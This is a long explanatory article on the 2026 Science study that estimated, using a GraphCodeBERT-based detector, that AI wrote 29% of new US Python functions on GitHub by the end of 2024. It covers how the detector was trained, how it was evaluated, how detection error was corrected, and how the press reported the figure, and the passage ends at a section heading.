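# The Complexity Science Hub study of AI-written Python code on GitHub

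## What did the study do, and what did it find?

In January 2026 the journal *Science* published *Who is using AI to code?*, a study of how much public computer code artificial intelligence (AI) writes. Its authors, Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs, Xiangnan Feng and Frank Neffke, trained a detector, a model that classifies code as written by a person or by AI. They ran it on code in the programming language Python that developers in six countries had posted on the website GitHub between 2019 and 2024. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions (short blocks of code that each do one job) in the United States at the end of that period.

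### GitHub, Python and the parts of a program

GitHub is a website where programmers store, collaborate on and publish code. It opened in 2008, belongs to Microsoft and had about 150 million users in May 2025. Code on GitHub is stored in repositories. A repository is roughly a project folder with its whole history attached, so anyone with access can see earlier versions of the code. Many companies keep their repositories private. Other repositories are open source, meaning anyone can read the code, reuse it and propose changes. Most commercial software is built on some open-source code.

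Developers save their work to a repository in commits. A commit is a bundle of changes to one or more files, and it may correct one typo or add a large new feature. According to GitHub's *Commits*, each commit has a unique ID that identifies what changed, when, and by whom. Researchers can use these records to reconstruct years of a developer's public work without asking the developer anything. The study measures output by the number of commits a developer makes in a quarter.

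Much of the code in a Python file comes in functions. A function has a name, usually takes some input, and does a single job, such as adding up a list of prices and returning the total with tax. The detector classifies code one function at a time. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) chose functions because they are small and self-contained but still have some substance, which a single line of code often lacks.

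A library is a package of ready-made code that a program can import. For example, a programmer who needs charts can import the library matplotlib instead of writing the drawing code. The libraries in a project therefore give a rough idea of what kind of program it is, and Daniotti and colleagues use them to see whether developers move into kinds of programming that are new to them.

Python is one of the most common programming languages. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), an annual poll by a question-and-answer site for programmers, 58% of respondents used Python and 62% used JavaScript, the most common language. However, the Complexity Science Hub researchers acknowledge that programmers who work in other languages may have taken up AI at a different pace.

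### The AI tools of 2021 to 2024

The study's data run from before programmers had useful AI help to a time when such help was ordinary. In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which works inside a developer's code editor and suggests how to continue the code, from the rest of a line to a whole function. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, followed in November 2022. A programmer could describe a task to it in English, get code back and paste it into a project. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, and competing companies brought out comparable ones. Daniotti and colleagues mark these events on their timeline of AI use.

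With most of these tools, a person still asked for each piece of code and decided where to put it. The 29% figure comes from data that end before coding agents, which carry out a programming task over many steps, became common. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reported that by October 2026 agents were starting about 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes into a project) on GitHub.

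### The authors and the paper's history

The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, led the study, and all four authors hold posts there or did during the study. Daniotti, the lead author, did the work as part of his PhD at the institute and has since become a researcher in the Netherlands, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Wachs is an associate professor at Corvinus University of Budapest. Neffke heads the institute's group on economic transformation and is a professor at IT:U, a university in Linz. Daniotti and Neffke conceived the research, Daniotti built the detector, and he and Wachs collected the data. Feng estimated how much the United States pays for programming work, a figure the authors needed to value the extra code. Austrian and Hungarian public research funds paid for the study, and the authors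 declared no competing interests.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) released a first version of the study, *Who is using AI to code?*, in June 2025 as a preprint, a paper made public before a journal has reviewed it. They submitted the paper to *Science* on 19 June. The journal accepted it on 29 December, put it online on 22 January 2026 and printed it on 19 February. The sample and several estimates changed between the preprint and the published version. The US figure, for example, went from 30.1% to 29%.

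The publicity also contains small discrepancies. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026) puts the number of developers at around 170,000, but the published paper gives 160,097. One passage of Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* dates the 29% to early 2025, although the data stop at the end of 2024. The published paper is the better source on both points.

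The authors also deposited their data in a public archive as *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026). The data include the detector's estimates for individual functions and a quarterly record of each US developer's activity, with coded identifiers instead of usernames. Other researchers can use them to rerun the analysis.

### Why the authors did not use a survey or an experiment

Before this study, the usual way to find out how much programmers used AI was to ask them. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, 76% of respondents were using AI tools in their development work or planning to, up from 70% in 2023 (Stack Overflow, 2024). That figure doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote, which could have been 5% or 50%. It counts a developer who asks ChatGPT for one function a month the same as one who lets it draft nearly everything, and it includes people who only plan to start.

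Later surveys have come somewhat closer to measuring how heavily programmers use AI. In a 2026 poll of more than 30,000 people, Stack Overflow found that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day, and that a third of daily users spend four hours or more a day with AI tools. But hours are hard to convert into amounts of code, because a programmer can spend an afternoon with a chatbot trying to understand an error and then change only one line.

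Trends over time are also harder to interpret because the survey's questions changed. From 2023 to 2025, the question was whether people currently used AI tools in their development process, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*. In 2026, it covered "AI tools or AI agents" in the respondent's role at work, and people selected the kinds they used. The survey also dropped the question about whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data had to identify professionals from a different answer. Part of any change between 2025 and 2026 may come from the new wording.

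Daniotti and colleagues cite research suggesting that people under-report their use of AI, especially at work, because they fear that others will judge them for it. If that reluctance is stronger in some countries or professions than in others, surveys would show differences in AI use that partly reflect how willing people are to admit it. Surveys also make it hard to compare countries, because many cover only one country, and those from different countries weight their samples differently and cover different periods.

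Experiments instead measure how AI affects people's work. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers give an AI tool to a randomly chosen group of workers and not to the rest. In a natural experiment, they use a similar division that arose without them, such as when a company introduces Copilot to some developers earlier than to others. Both designs are good at separating cause from coincidence, which is why Daniotti and colleagues call them indispensable. But they typically record who has access to the tool rather than how much they use it. Suppose 100 developers get a tool, 50 never open it, and the other 50 produce 10% more. If they all started from the same level, the experiment reports a 5% increase for the whole group. This correctly measures the effect of offering the tool, but not the effect of a given amount of use. Trials also tend to be short, so they can miss effects that take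 a year or two to appear.

Daniotti and colleagues wanted to measure actual AI use by the same individuals over several years, on the same scale in every country. They measured it from code on GitHub, so the results didn't depend on developers remembering or admitting that they had used AI. GitHub's record goes back to well before Copilot, which gives a baseline from a time when the true AI share was close to zero. The detector classifies each function separately, so the result is a proportion of code that can rise or fall for a single developer from one quarter to the next.

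The detector makes mistakes, and a survey respondent who says "I use Copilot" is in one respect better evidence than a model's guess about who wrote a function. The detector also examines only finished code. If a developer asks a chatbot how to design a program and then types every line by hand, the detector may well classify the code as human-written, even though AI helped to shape it. The researchers did not randomly assign developers to use AI. They can check whether a developer's output rises with their AI use, but this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial provides. Detection works best for measuring how much people use AI and where, which surveys and trials had measured poorly.

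### Whose code the authors examined

For the United States, the researchers tried to include every GitHub user they could identify who had contributed to open-source Python projects, 100,097 in all. For China, France, Germany, India and Russia, they drew a random sample of 2,000 developers per country for each of six years. These samples add 60,000, bringing the total to 160,097.

In the preprint, the researchers used the locations that GitHub users state on their profiles, though many users leave this field blank. They compared the number of users per country with counts based on internet addresses, and the two matched closely. The sample still excludes developers who give no location and those who work only in private repositories.

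The researchers then downloaded the projects and extracted about 31 million commits, made from the start of 2019 to the end of 2024. From these they obtained 5 million functions to classify. There were far fewer functions than commits because many commits change no function, or only a few lines of one. The researchers wanted functions that were new or largely rewritten, since a small edit to an old function is little evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote the rest.

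The US data are much denser than the data for the other countries, so the authors use all six countries to compare how far AI had spread, but only US developers to examine who uses AI most and whether output rises with use.

### The main findings

The AI share in the list below is the estimated fraction of new or largely rewritten Python functions that AI wrote, corrected for the detector's errors. The country figures come from the Complexity Science Hub, and the rest come from the paper in *Science*.

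- At the end of 2024 the AI share was 29% in the United States, 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China.
- Developers who had just joined GitHub had an AI share of 37%, against 27% for those with the longest history on the site. Men and women did not differ.
- A rise in a US developer's AI share from zero to 29% went with 3.6% more commits per quarter.
- Only experienced developers showed this gain. For them the figure was 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant change.
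- At 3.6%, the extra code would be worth $23 billion to $38 billion a year in the United States.

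## How does the detector tell AI-written functions from human ones?

The researchers built the detector from GraphCodeBERT, an existing language model for code. They trained it further on several thousand Python functions, each labeled as written by a person or by AI. Training adjusted the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly matched the labels, without hand-written rules such as "long comments mean AI". The choice of example functions therefore largely determines what the detector can recognize.

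### The human examples

Daniotti and colleagues used functions from 2018, before any AI tool could write useful ones, to be sure that a person had written them. According to the preprint, they drew these functions at random from GitHub, the same source as the code they wanted to classify.

Programming habits change, so if every human example dated from 2018 and every AI example from 2023 or later, the detector could score well just by separating old-fashioned code from modern code. It would then mislabel modern human code as AI-written. To prevent this, the researchers added human code from the HumanEval datasets for 2022 and 2024. HumanEval is a collection of short programming problems with correct solutions, made to test how well language models write code.

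This addition is probably small. The preprint reports 4,000 human examples in total, and the original HumanEval has 164 problems. If both sets are that size, more than 90% of the human examples still come from 2018. HumanEval solutions also solve small, self-contained puzzles, such as checking whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance, while functions in working projects are often messier.

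### The AI examples

For each human function, the researchers had one language model describe in English what the function does, what input it takes and what it returns. A second language model then wrote a new function from this description. The preprint lists three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, as the ones that produced the AI code. In a short prompt, the researchers told the model that it was an expert Python programmer and asked for code that fulfilled the description, with no explanation before or after.

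Each AI function therefore does roughly the same job as a human one. If the human examples mostly downloaded web pages and the AI examples mostly sorted lists, the detector could label nearly all of them correctly by recognising sorting. It would then fail on real projects, where people write sorting functions too.

The model that writes the AI version of each function sees only an English description of the human code, so it has to supply its own names and structure. Asking a model to rewrite the human code directly would be simpler, but the result would tend to keep the original's variable names and order of steps, making the AI example partly human. Daniotti and colleagues say that using two models, one to describe the code and one to write the new version, avoids such unnecessarily strong correlations. Most of the benefit probably comes from withholding the original code, which the researchers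 could also have done with a single model in a fresh conversation.

Every AI-written example was generated from a complete, orderly description, which is a drawback because programmers often work differently. They may paste in half-finished code and ask for a fix, or give a one-line request, and the code they get back may look different from these examples.

### What the differences can look like

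The two functions below are invented. Both read a file of weather records, skip the first line, and average the temperatures in the third column. The first is in the style of a person writing quickly for their own use:

```python
def avg_temp(fn):
    tot = 0; n = 0
    for l in open(fn).readlines()[1:]:   # skip header
        p = l.split(',')
        if p[2].strip():
            tot += float(p[2])
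            n += 1
    return tot/n
```

The second is in the style of a chatbot working from a description:

```python
def calculate_average_temperature(file_path):
    """
    Calculate the average temperature from a CSV file.

    Args:
        file_path (str): Path to the CSV file.

    Returns:
        float: The average temperature, or None if there are no readings.
    """
    temperatures = []

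    with open(file_path, "r") as file:
        next(file)  # Skip the header row
        for line in file:
            value = line.split(",")[2].strip()
            if value:
                temperatures.append(float(value))

    if not temperatures:
        return None

    return sum(temperatures) / len(temperatures)
```

The second function spells out its names in full, begins with a formal description, and closes the file when it is done. It also handles a file with no readings, which would make the first function divide by zero and crash. These features don't prove that AI wrote it, because many programmers write this way, especially in code that others will use, and a chatbot will produce terse code if someone asks for it. The detector combines many such weak clues into one probability.

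### How GraphCodeBERT represents a function

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *GraphCodeBERT*, started from the earlier model CodeBERT and added information about how values move through a program. CodeBERT has 12 layers and 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, according to *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (2022). It is far smaller than the chatbots whose code the detector has to recognise, which helps when there are 5 million functions to classify. Models of this type turn a piece of code into a list of numbers that other software can use, and don't chat or write programs.

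GraphCodeBERT takes the comments, the code and the variables as input. The model handles text as tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of words. In the line `tot += float(p[2])`, for example, `float` and the brackets are tokens.

GraphCodeBERT represents variables with a data-flow graph, which records where each variable's value comes from. In the first function above, `p` gets its value from `l`, the running total `tot` gets its value from `p` and its own previous value, and the result comes from `tot` and `n`. These links stay the same when variables are renamed, so they carry information even when the names are unhelpful.

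Guo and colleagues illustrate the benefit of data flow with a function that computes the sum and mean of some numbers and returns the sum. They paired it with a comment saying that it returns the sum, and GraphCodeBERT estimated a 0.66 probability that the comment matched the code. When they changed the function to return the mean, the estimate fell to 0.46. The estimate from a version of the model without data flow fell only from 0.87 to 0.86, so that version missed the error.

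Guo and colleagues had already trained GraphCodeBERT on 2.3 million documented functions in six programming languages, including Python. They selected 15% of the tokens, hid most of those, and trained the model to recover the originals from the surrounding code. They also hid some of the data-flow links and trained it to predict them. This training needs no labels because the hidden parts are the right answers. The model learns how code usually looks, so a few thousand labelled functions can be enough to turn it into a detector.

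The model first represents each token and each variable as a vector of 768 numbers. Each of its 12 layers then updates every vector using information from others. A variable's vector takes in information from the variables that supply its value and from the place in the code where it appears. The vector for a special marker at the start of the input gathers information from the comments, the code and the variables. After the last layer, the marker's vector summarizes the whole function. Guo and colleagues use this summary to match functions to search queries, and classifiers built on such models usually use it too.

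It isn't certain how much the data-flow graph contributes to the detector. The published paper says the detector uses tokens, comments and data flow. The preprint, which describes the set-up in more detail, mentions splitting the code into tokens but not the separate step of extracting the graph.

### Training the detector

According to the preprint, the researchers added a linear layer to GraphCodeBERT because the model doesn't classify code as human or AI-written on its own. The layer multiplies each number in the summary by a weight and adds up the results, once to get a "human" score and once to get an "AI" score. A standard formula called softmax then converts the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the AI score is 2 and the human score is 0, the probability of AI is e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.88.

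At first the weights in the new layer are arbitrary, so the probabilities are close to guesses. Training improves them by reducing the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. For a single function, the loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If AI wrote the function and the model put the probability of AI at 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. A confident mistake therefore produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one. After each batch of functions, the training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to lower it.

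The researchers adjusted all of GraphCodeBERT's parameters in this way, as well as the new layer. This is called fine-tuning, because the model starts from what it has already learned and changes only a little at each step. The preprint gives these settings:

- The researchers used 80% of the labelled functions for training and held back 20% for evaluation.
- They went through the training functions ten times (ten epochs), in batches of 32.
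- They cut off any function longer than 512 tokens, perhaps 50 lines of ordinary Python, so the detector works from the beginning of a long function.
- They tested the model on the held-back functions after every epoch and kept the version that did best.

The reported accuracy may be slightly too high. The preprint suggests that the same 20% of functions was used both to choose the best of ten versions of the model and to score it, so some of that version's lead may be luck. A third set of functions, used only for the final score, would have avoided this. The effect is probably small because there were only ten versions of one model to choose from.

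### The debt to GPTSniffer

The detector's design closely follows GPTSniffer, a detector of ChatGPT-written code that Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues (2023) presented in *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?* GPTSniffer also puts a classifier on top of a pre-trained code model, CodeBERT. *AICD Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for code detectors, describes it as one of the first systematic approaches to the problem. The study's preprint says GPTSniffer detects JavaScript code, but Nguyen and colleagues worked with Java, a different language.

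GPTSniffer's developers built it because detectors made for ordinary text did badly on code. GPTZero, a commercial detector, correctly classified 64 of 100 Java snippets, and OpenAI's own text classifier correctly classified 61 of another 100. GPTSniffer got 99 right in each set. Much of any program follows from the rules of the language and gives no sign of who wrote it. For instance, GPTZero highlighted a standard line that appears in nearly every Java program as likely AI-written.

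Nguyen and colleagues also found that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on where the test code comes from. They took 601 human solutions to exercises in a Java textbook and had ChatGPT solve the same exercises. When they trained and tested GPTSniffer on these pairs, it made no mistakes in six of eight versions of the experiment and very few in the other two. They then tested the textbook-trained detector on popular human snippets from GitHub and ChatGPT's answers to a separate set of requests, and its accuracy fell to 62%. It flagged every ChatGPT snippet, but also three-quarters of the human ones.

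When the researchers mixed code from all these sources and used part of it for training, accuracy recovered to between 90% and 96%. They ran eight versions of the experiment, which differed in what they had removed from the code. Accuracy was highest without comments and lowest when they had also removed line breaks, tabs and the lines that import other code. So, at least in Java, a detector doesn't need comments as conspicuous as those in the invented chatbot function above.

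The main lesson for the GitHub study is that the training examples should resemble the code to be classified. The human examples match that code fairly well, since nearly all of them probably come from GitHub. The AI examples may match it less well because the researchers generated them with a fixed procedure. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (2024) also found that GPTSniffer generalizes poorly to other programming languages, tasks and AI models.

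### Accuracy on held-back functions

Daniotti and colleagues report that the detector had a ROC AUC of 0.96 on functions it had not trained on. This means there is a 96% chance that it gives a randomly chosen AI function a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

Suppose three AI-written functions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three human-written ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair an AI function with a human one, and the AI function scores higher in all but one, the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

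The name AUC, short for "area under the curve", comes from another way of calculating the same number. To turn scores into yes-or-no answers, the researchers have to choose a threshold above which a function counts as AI-written. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 catches two of the three AI functions and flags no human ones. Lowering it to 0.3 catches all three but also flags one human function. The ROC curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It therefore measures how well the detector ranks functions, whatever threshold the researchers choose.

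The paper also reports an "Average Rate of True positives" of 0.95. This appears to be the true positive rate, the fraction of AI-written functions that the detector flags, so it would miss about one in 20. The preprint instead gives a related measure, an average precision of 0.97. A true positive rate alone isn't enough to judge a detector, because one that flagged everything would score 1. In the test on unrelated code, GPTSniffer had a true positive rate of 1 but was wrong about most human snippets. The high AUC makes such a result unlikely here, but the false positive rate still matters a great deal, and the researchers need both rates to correct their estimate of the AI share.

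These are good results for a modest amount of training data. A CodeBERT-based detector in *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.99 after training on 114,000 samples, with AI code from nine language models. The two detectors were tested on different functions, so we can't tell from their scores which is better. Each detector's test code also came from the same collection as its training code, which Nguyen and colleagues found makes detection easier.

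Other researchers can examine the GitHub detector's mistakes, because *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* includes a file of labelled functions with their code, true labels and the detector's predictions.

### Newer models and real conversations

Daniotti and colleagues ran two further tests on code from outside the original training procedure. The first used code from newer language models, most of them released after the study period. According to file names in the deposited data, these were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI. The second used code from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between ordinary users and ChatGPT. The WildChat files cover GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are also on the preprint's list of training models.

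The detector still worked in both tests, though with "somewhat lower accuracy", and retraining it on code from the newer models improved its performance. The paper's main text doesn't give the size of the drop and refers readers to the supplement.

The WildChat test is the more relevant of the two to the 29% figure. It uses requests that real users wrote in their own words, so it checks whether the detector depends on the orderly descriptions used to produce the training examples. It doesn't cover code that Copilot suggested inside an editor or code that a programmer reworked before saving.

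The newer models could have written almost none of the code in the study, because DeepSeek-V3 came out in the last week of December 2024, days before the data end, and the other three followed in 2025. Testing them is still useful for the earlier period, because programmers in 2024 also used models from companies other than OpenAI. If a detector trained on OpenAI's models can recognise code from Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, it has probably learned patterns shared by code from different AI models. The gain from retraining suggests that some of those patterns change between model generations, so extending the measurements beyond 2024 would require updating the detector regularly.

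## How was the 29% calculated, and what is it a share of?

The detector wrongly flags some human-written functions and misses some AI-written ones, so the fraction it flags can differ from the true AI share. That fraction tends to be too high when people wrote most of the code. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues derive a formula that corrects for this, provided they know how often the detector makes each kind of mistake.

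### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

If AI wrote 2,900 of 10,000 new functions, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% would flag 2,755 of them and miss 145. With a false positive rate of 5%, it would also flag 355 of the 7,100 functions that people wrote. In total, it would flag 3,110 functions, or 31.1%, although the AI share is 29%.

The researchers have to work backwards, from the flagged rate to the AI share. Let *y* be the AI share, *d* the flagged rate, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. The AI-written functions that the detector flags make up a fraction *t* × *y* of all functions. The human-written functions that it flags make up *f* × (1 − *y*). By the law of total probability, the flagged rate is the sum of the two:

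*d* = *t* × *y* + *f* × (1 − *y*)

Collecting the terms that contain *y* gives *d* = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *y*. Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *t* − *f* then gives the AI share:

*y* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the example, the AI share is (0.311 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.261 / 0.90 = 0.29. Subtracting 0.05 removes the flags that the detector would raise even if nobody used AI. Dividing by 0.90 is necessary because the flagged rate can only range from 5%, when people wrote everything, to 95%, when AI did, so a 90-point rise in the flagged rate corresponds to a 100-point rise in the AI share.

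The 95% comes from the published paper, but the 5% is an illustration, because the paper's main text gives no false positive rate. To produce the same AI share, a detector would have to flag 29.0% of functions if its false positive rate were 2%, and 34.7% if it were 10%. So the correction could be close to zero or almost six percentage points.

The correction matters most when AI-written code is rare. With the rates in the example, if AI wrote 5% of functions, 9.5% would be flagged, half of them wrongly. Without the correction, AI would appear to have written 5% of functions years before Copilot existed. A nearly sixfold rise in the AI share, from 5% to 29%, would look like a rise of just over threefold, from 9.5% to 31.1%.

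The formula corrects the total but can't identify which functions the detector got wrong. It can also give impossible answers for small samples. If a developer wrote eight functions and the detector flagged none, the formula puts the developer's AI share at −5.6%. Such errors mostly average out over many thousands of functions, and Daniotti and colleagues note that this makes their estimates for whole countries relatively precise. More data wouldn't fix a mistake in the detector's assumed error rates, however. The researchers measured those rates on their labelled examples, so if the detector makes more or fewer mistakes on real projects, the 29% is wrong too.

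It isn't entirely clear whether the researchers counted flagged functions or averaged the detector's probabilities. The preprint defines the rates as fractions of functions flagged, but also describes the formula as a correction to averaged probabilities. The deposited data contain a number between 0 and 1 for each function, which fits averaging. The algebra is the same either way. With averages, *t* is the mean probability the detector gives to AI-written examples, and *f* is the mean for human-written ones. If these were 0.92 and 0.06, a mean of 0.31 on GitHub code would again give an AI share of 29%.

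### Which functions count

In the preprint, the researchers kept a function only if the developer had changed more than 80% of its lines in a commit. A new function always passes. A rewrite of an existing 20-line function passes if it changes at least 17 lines, because 16 is exactly 80%. The published paper describes these functions as ones that developers "created or substantially changed", and only the preprint gives the exact threshold.

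The count covers only public Python projects, and it assigns developers to a country by the location on their profile, not by where their employer or customer is. An engineer in Boston who works for a German company therefore counts towards the US figure.

Each function counts once, whatever its length, so AI's share of functions can differ a lot from its share of lines. Suppose AI wrote three functions of 30 lines each and people wrote seven of 10 lines each. AI wrote 30% of the functions but 56% of the lines. If the lengths were swapped, AI would still have written 30% of the functions but only 12.5% of the lines. Daniotti and colleagues don't report AI's share of lines, and there is no simple way to calculate it from the share of functions.

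Counting functions also gives more weight to developers who write more of them. The 29% doesn't measure how many developers use AI. Among 100 developers who each write the same number of functions, the AI share would be 29% whether 29 of them used AI for every function and the rest never used it, or all 100 used it for 29% of their functions.

The 29% is a share of recent work, although the published abstract's wording, "AI writes an estimated 29% of Python functions in the US", could be read as a share of all existing Python functions. If a project began 2024 with 10,000 human-written functions and added 1,000 during the year, 290 of them written by AI, then AI would have written 2.6% of the project's functions by the end of the year.

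The count leaves out a good deal of programming. It excludes Python code written outside functions, as in many short data analysis scripts. It also excludes settings files, documentation, and most bug fixes, because fixes usually change only a few lines of a function. The AI share therefore measures how much AI contributes when developers build something new or rewrite a function from scratch. The share could be higher or lower in everyday maintenance.

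### Functions that a person and an AI both worked on

Daniotti and colleagues describe their target in one place as code written "with substantial AI assistance" and elsewhere as AI-generated code. They did not have to decide how much assistance is substantial, because each training example was written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI model. No set percentage of AI-written lines makes a function count as AI-written. When a function mixes human and AI writing, the result depends on which clues remain in the code and on when the developer saved it.

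Suppose a developer asks ChatGPT for a function, renames the variables, deletes the long description at the top and fixes a bug. If she saves only the finished version, the detector checks a new function with some of the clues gone, and may or may not flag it. If she saves ChatGPT's version first and edits it the next day, the detector will probably flag the first version, and her edits then count only if they change more than 80% of the lines. Two developers can therefore do the same work and get different results because one saves more often.

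The reverse also happens, when a person writes a function and AI tidies it up. Say a developer saves a 20-line function, then asks a chatbot to document it. If the chatbot only adds 10 lines of description, just 10 of the 30 lines are new, and the function is left out of the count. But if it also renames the variables, it may change nearly every line. The function then passes the 80% test, and the detector may well flag it, even though a person worked out what the code should do and how.

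Short completions have little effect on the 29% because the detector classifies whole functions, not individual lines. If a developer types 37 lines of a new 40-line function and Copilot completes the other three, the detector will most likely classify the function as human-written. If Copilot instead adds three lines to an existing 40-line function, the researchers exclude the function because only 7% of it has changed. But when a developer types only a function's name and Copilot writes the remaining 15 lines, the result may count as one AI-written function, just as if ChatGPT had written all of it. The detector reads only the first 512 tokens, so it misses AI-written lines that come later in very long functions.

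If the researchers averaged probabilities, a function that was hard to classify would add a value such as 0.4 to the total instead of 0 or 1. That value would be the estimated probability that the function as a whole was AI-written, not an estimate that AI wrote 40% of it.

Some functions probably pass the 80% test without containing any new code. When a programmer moves a function into a class, a larger unit of Python code, every line gains an indent, and the commit shows every line as changed. The preprint mentions no filter for such cases. Counting old human-written functions this way would slightly lower the AI share.

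### The rise from 2020 to 2024

According to the preprint, the US AI share was 0% in 2020. Neffke said in the Complexity Science Hub's press release that it was around 5% in 2022 and nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024. If the 5% figure is for mid-2022, the share then grew by about 10 percentage points a year.

Daniotti and colleagues found that the growth was uneven, with abrupt increases around the preview of Copilot, the launch of ChatGPT, and the release of GPT-4 and similar models. The last two events were only four months apart, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the rise in 2023.

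These jumps are evidence that the detector is picking up AI use and not just a gradual change in how people write Python. Programmers may well have been using longer names or writing more documentation each year, but that would have produced a smooth rise from 2019 onwards, not one that sped up just when new AI tools came out.

The low figure for 2022 probably understates AI's contribution that year. Copilot was the main AI coding tool for most of 2022, and many of its suggestions were completions of a line or two, which the function count mostly misses. The detector also wasn't trained on code from Codex, Copilot's original model. When ChatGPT arrived, programmers could more easily get a whole function from a description, which is the kind of AI use the study measures best. Part of the growth after 2022 may therefore reflect a change in how programmers used AI, on top of an increase in how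 much they used it.

The study's curve stops at the end of 2024 and can't be safely extended to the present. Rojas reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026) that the share of pull requests started by coding agents rose from 17% in March 2026 to over 40% six months later. An agent's pull request may contain dozens of functions or none, so these percentages can't be added to the study's curve. But they show that a figure for AI coding can go out of date within months.

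### How the numbers changed before publication

Numbers from both the preprint and the published paper are still in circulation. The table compares the main ones.

| | Preprint, June 2025 | *Science*, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US AI share at the end of 2024 | 30.1% | 29% |
| Commits | 80 million | 31 million |
| Functions classified | 31 million | 5 million |
| Developers | 200,000 | 160,097 |

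In the preprint, 31 million is the number of functions, but in the published paper it is the number of commits. The published figures work out to about one function for every six commits, though mixing the two versions could wrongly suggest one function per commit.

Part of the fall in the number of developers seems to come from dropping a year of data. The preprint mentions 70,000 yearly observations of developers outside the United States, which matches samples of 2,000 developers a year in each of five countries for seven years. The published paper has 60,000, which matches six years. The US numbers are less clear, because the preprint's methods section refers to about 300,000 users with US locations, but its abstract gives only 200,000 developers for the whole study. Perhaps many of these users never contributed a function that the researchers could classify.

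The number of commits fell by about three-fifths, but the number of functions fell by about five-sixths, so the researchers got fewer functions from each commit than before. The paper's main text doesn't explain the larger drop in functions. The researchers may have applied a stricter filter or removed duplicates, but this is a guess.

Removing most of the functions changed the US AI share by only about one percentage point, which suggests that the share doesn't depend heavily on which functions the researchers included. This doesn't show that the detector is right, since a detector that overestimates AI use would do so in both large and small samples. The estimated increase in commits changed more, from 2.4% to 3.6%.

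Early news coverage used the preprint's numbers, which the published ones have since replaced. The Stack's *US devs most likely to use AI to write code*, for example, reported the 30.1%, the 80 million commits and the 200,000 developers.

### How others reported the figure

By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of new or largely rewritten Python functions in public GitHub projects by developers who gave a US location. Most news reports left out some of these details.

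The date was the first detail lost in coverage of the 29%. On 29 January 2026, Fortune (2026) correctly described the measurement as covering Python functions on GitHub, but wrote that about 29% of those in the United States "are now AI-written". By then the data were 13 months old. Corvinus University of Budapest also used "now" in its press release, although it gave the right date further down. Daniotti and colleagues encouraged the mistake in their own summaries. Their abstract in *Science* begins the sentence about the 29% with "Currently", which they kept when the paper went to print in February 2026, and their summary of the deposited data uses "Today".

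The early 2025 date in the Complexity Science Hub's press release may come from a remark by Wachs in the same release. He mentioned Chinese breakthroughs such as DeepSeek, "released after our data ends in early 2025". This reads as though the data end in early 2025, but he may have meant that the breakthroughs came then, after the data had ended. DeepSeek's best-known model, R1, came out in January 2025. Inavate's *AI is already writing nearly a third of all new software code* repeated the early 2025 date. ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US* dated the 29% to the end of 2024 but also printed Wachs's remark.

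Changing "Python functions in public projects" to "code" is a bigger error than getting the date wrong by a few months, because the study has no data on other code. The Complexity Science Hub's headline used the phrase "almost one-third of new software code", and Inavate's used "all new software code". Before the paper was published, Healthcare Economist's *AI Economics* (2025) had already described the preprint's 30.1% as nearly a third of code in the United States. Rounding 29% up to a third is a smaller problem, though it adds about four percentage points, which is more than the difference between the preprint's figure and the published one.

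Python makes up only about 17% of the code on GitHub, according to an estimate that Daniotti and colleagues use. If AI wrote 29% of the Python and 15% of everything else, it would have written about 17% of all the code on GitHub. If it wrote 40% of everything else, the overall figure would be about 38%. We can't tell from the study which of these is closer, and neither calculation includes companies' private code.

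*AI in software dev*, Masiero's report for heise, kept the restriction to Python but described the code as coming from the US software industry. Public GitHub projects include a lot of professional work, but also coursework, research code and hobby projects, and the study didn't separate them. The authors argue that their results may carry over to other settings, but they didn't measure code from those settings.

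Reports also differ on whether AI wrote the functions or helped with them. IT:U's *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code* uses "writes" in its title and "assisted" in its text. "Assisted" is safer for a single flagged function, since a person may have specified, corrected and tested it before saving. But it is too broad to describe the 29%, because it also covers every function for which a developer asked a chatbot for advice or accepted a few completed lines, and the detector misses most of those. The share of functions that had some help from AI was therefore probably higher than 29%.

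## How far can the detector be trusted on real code?

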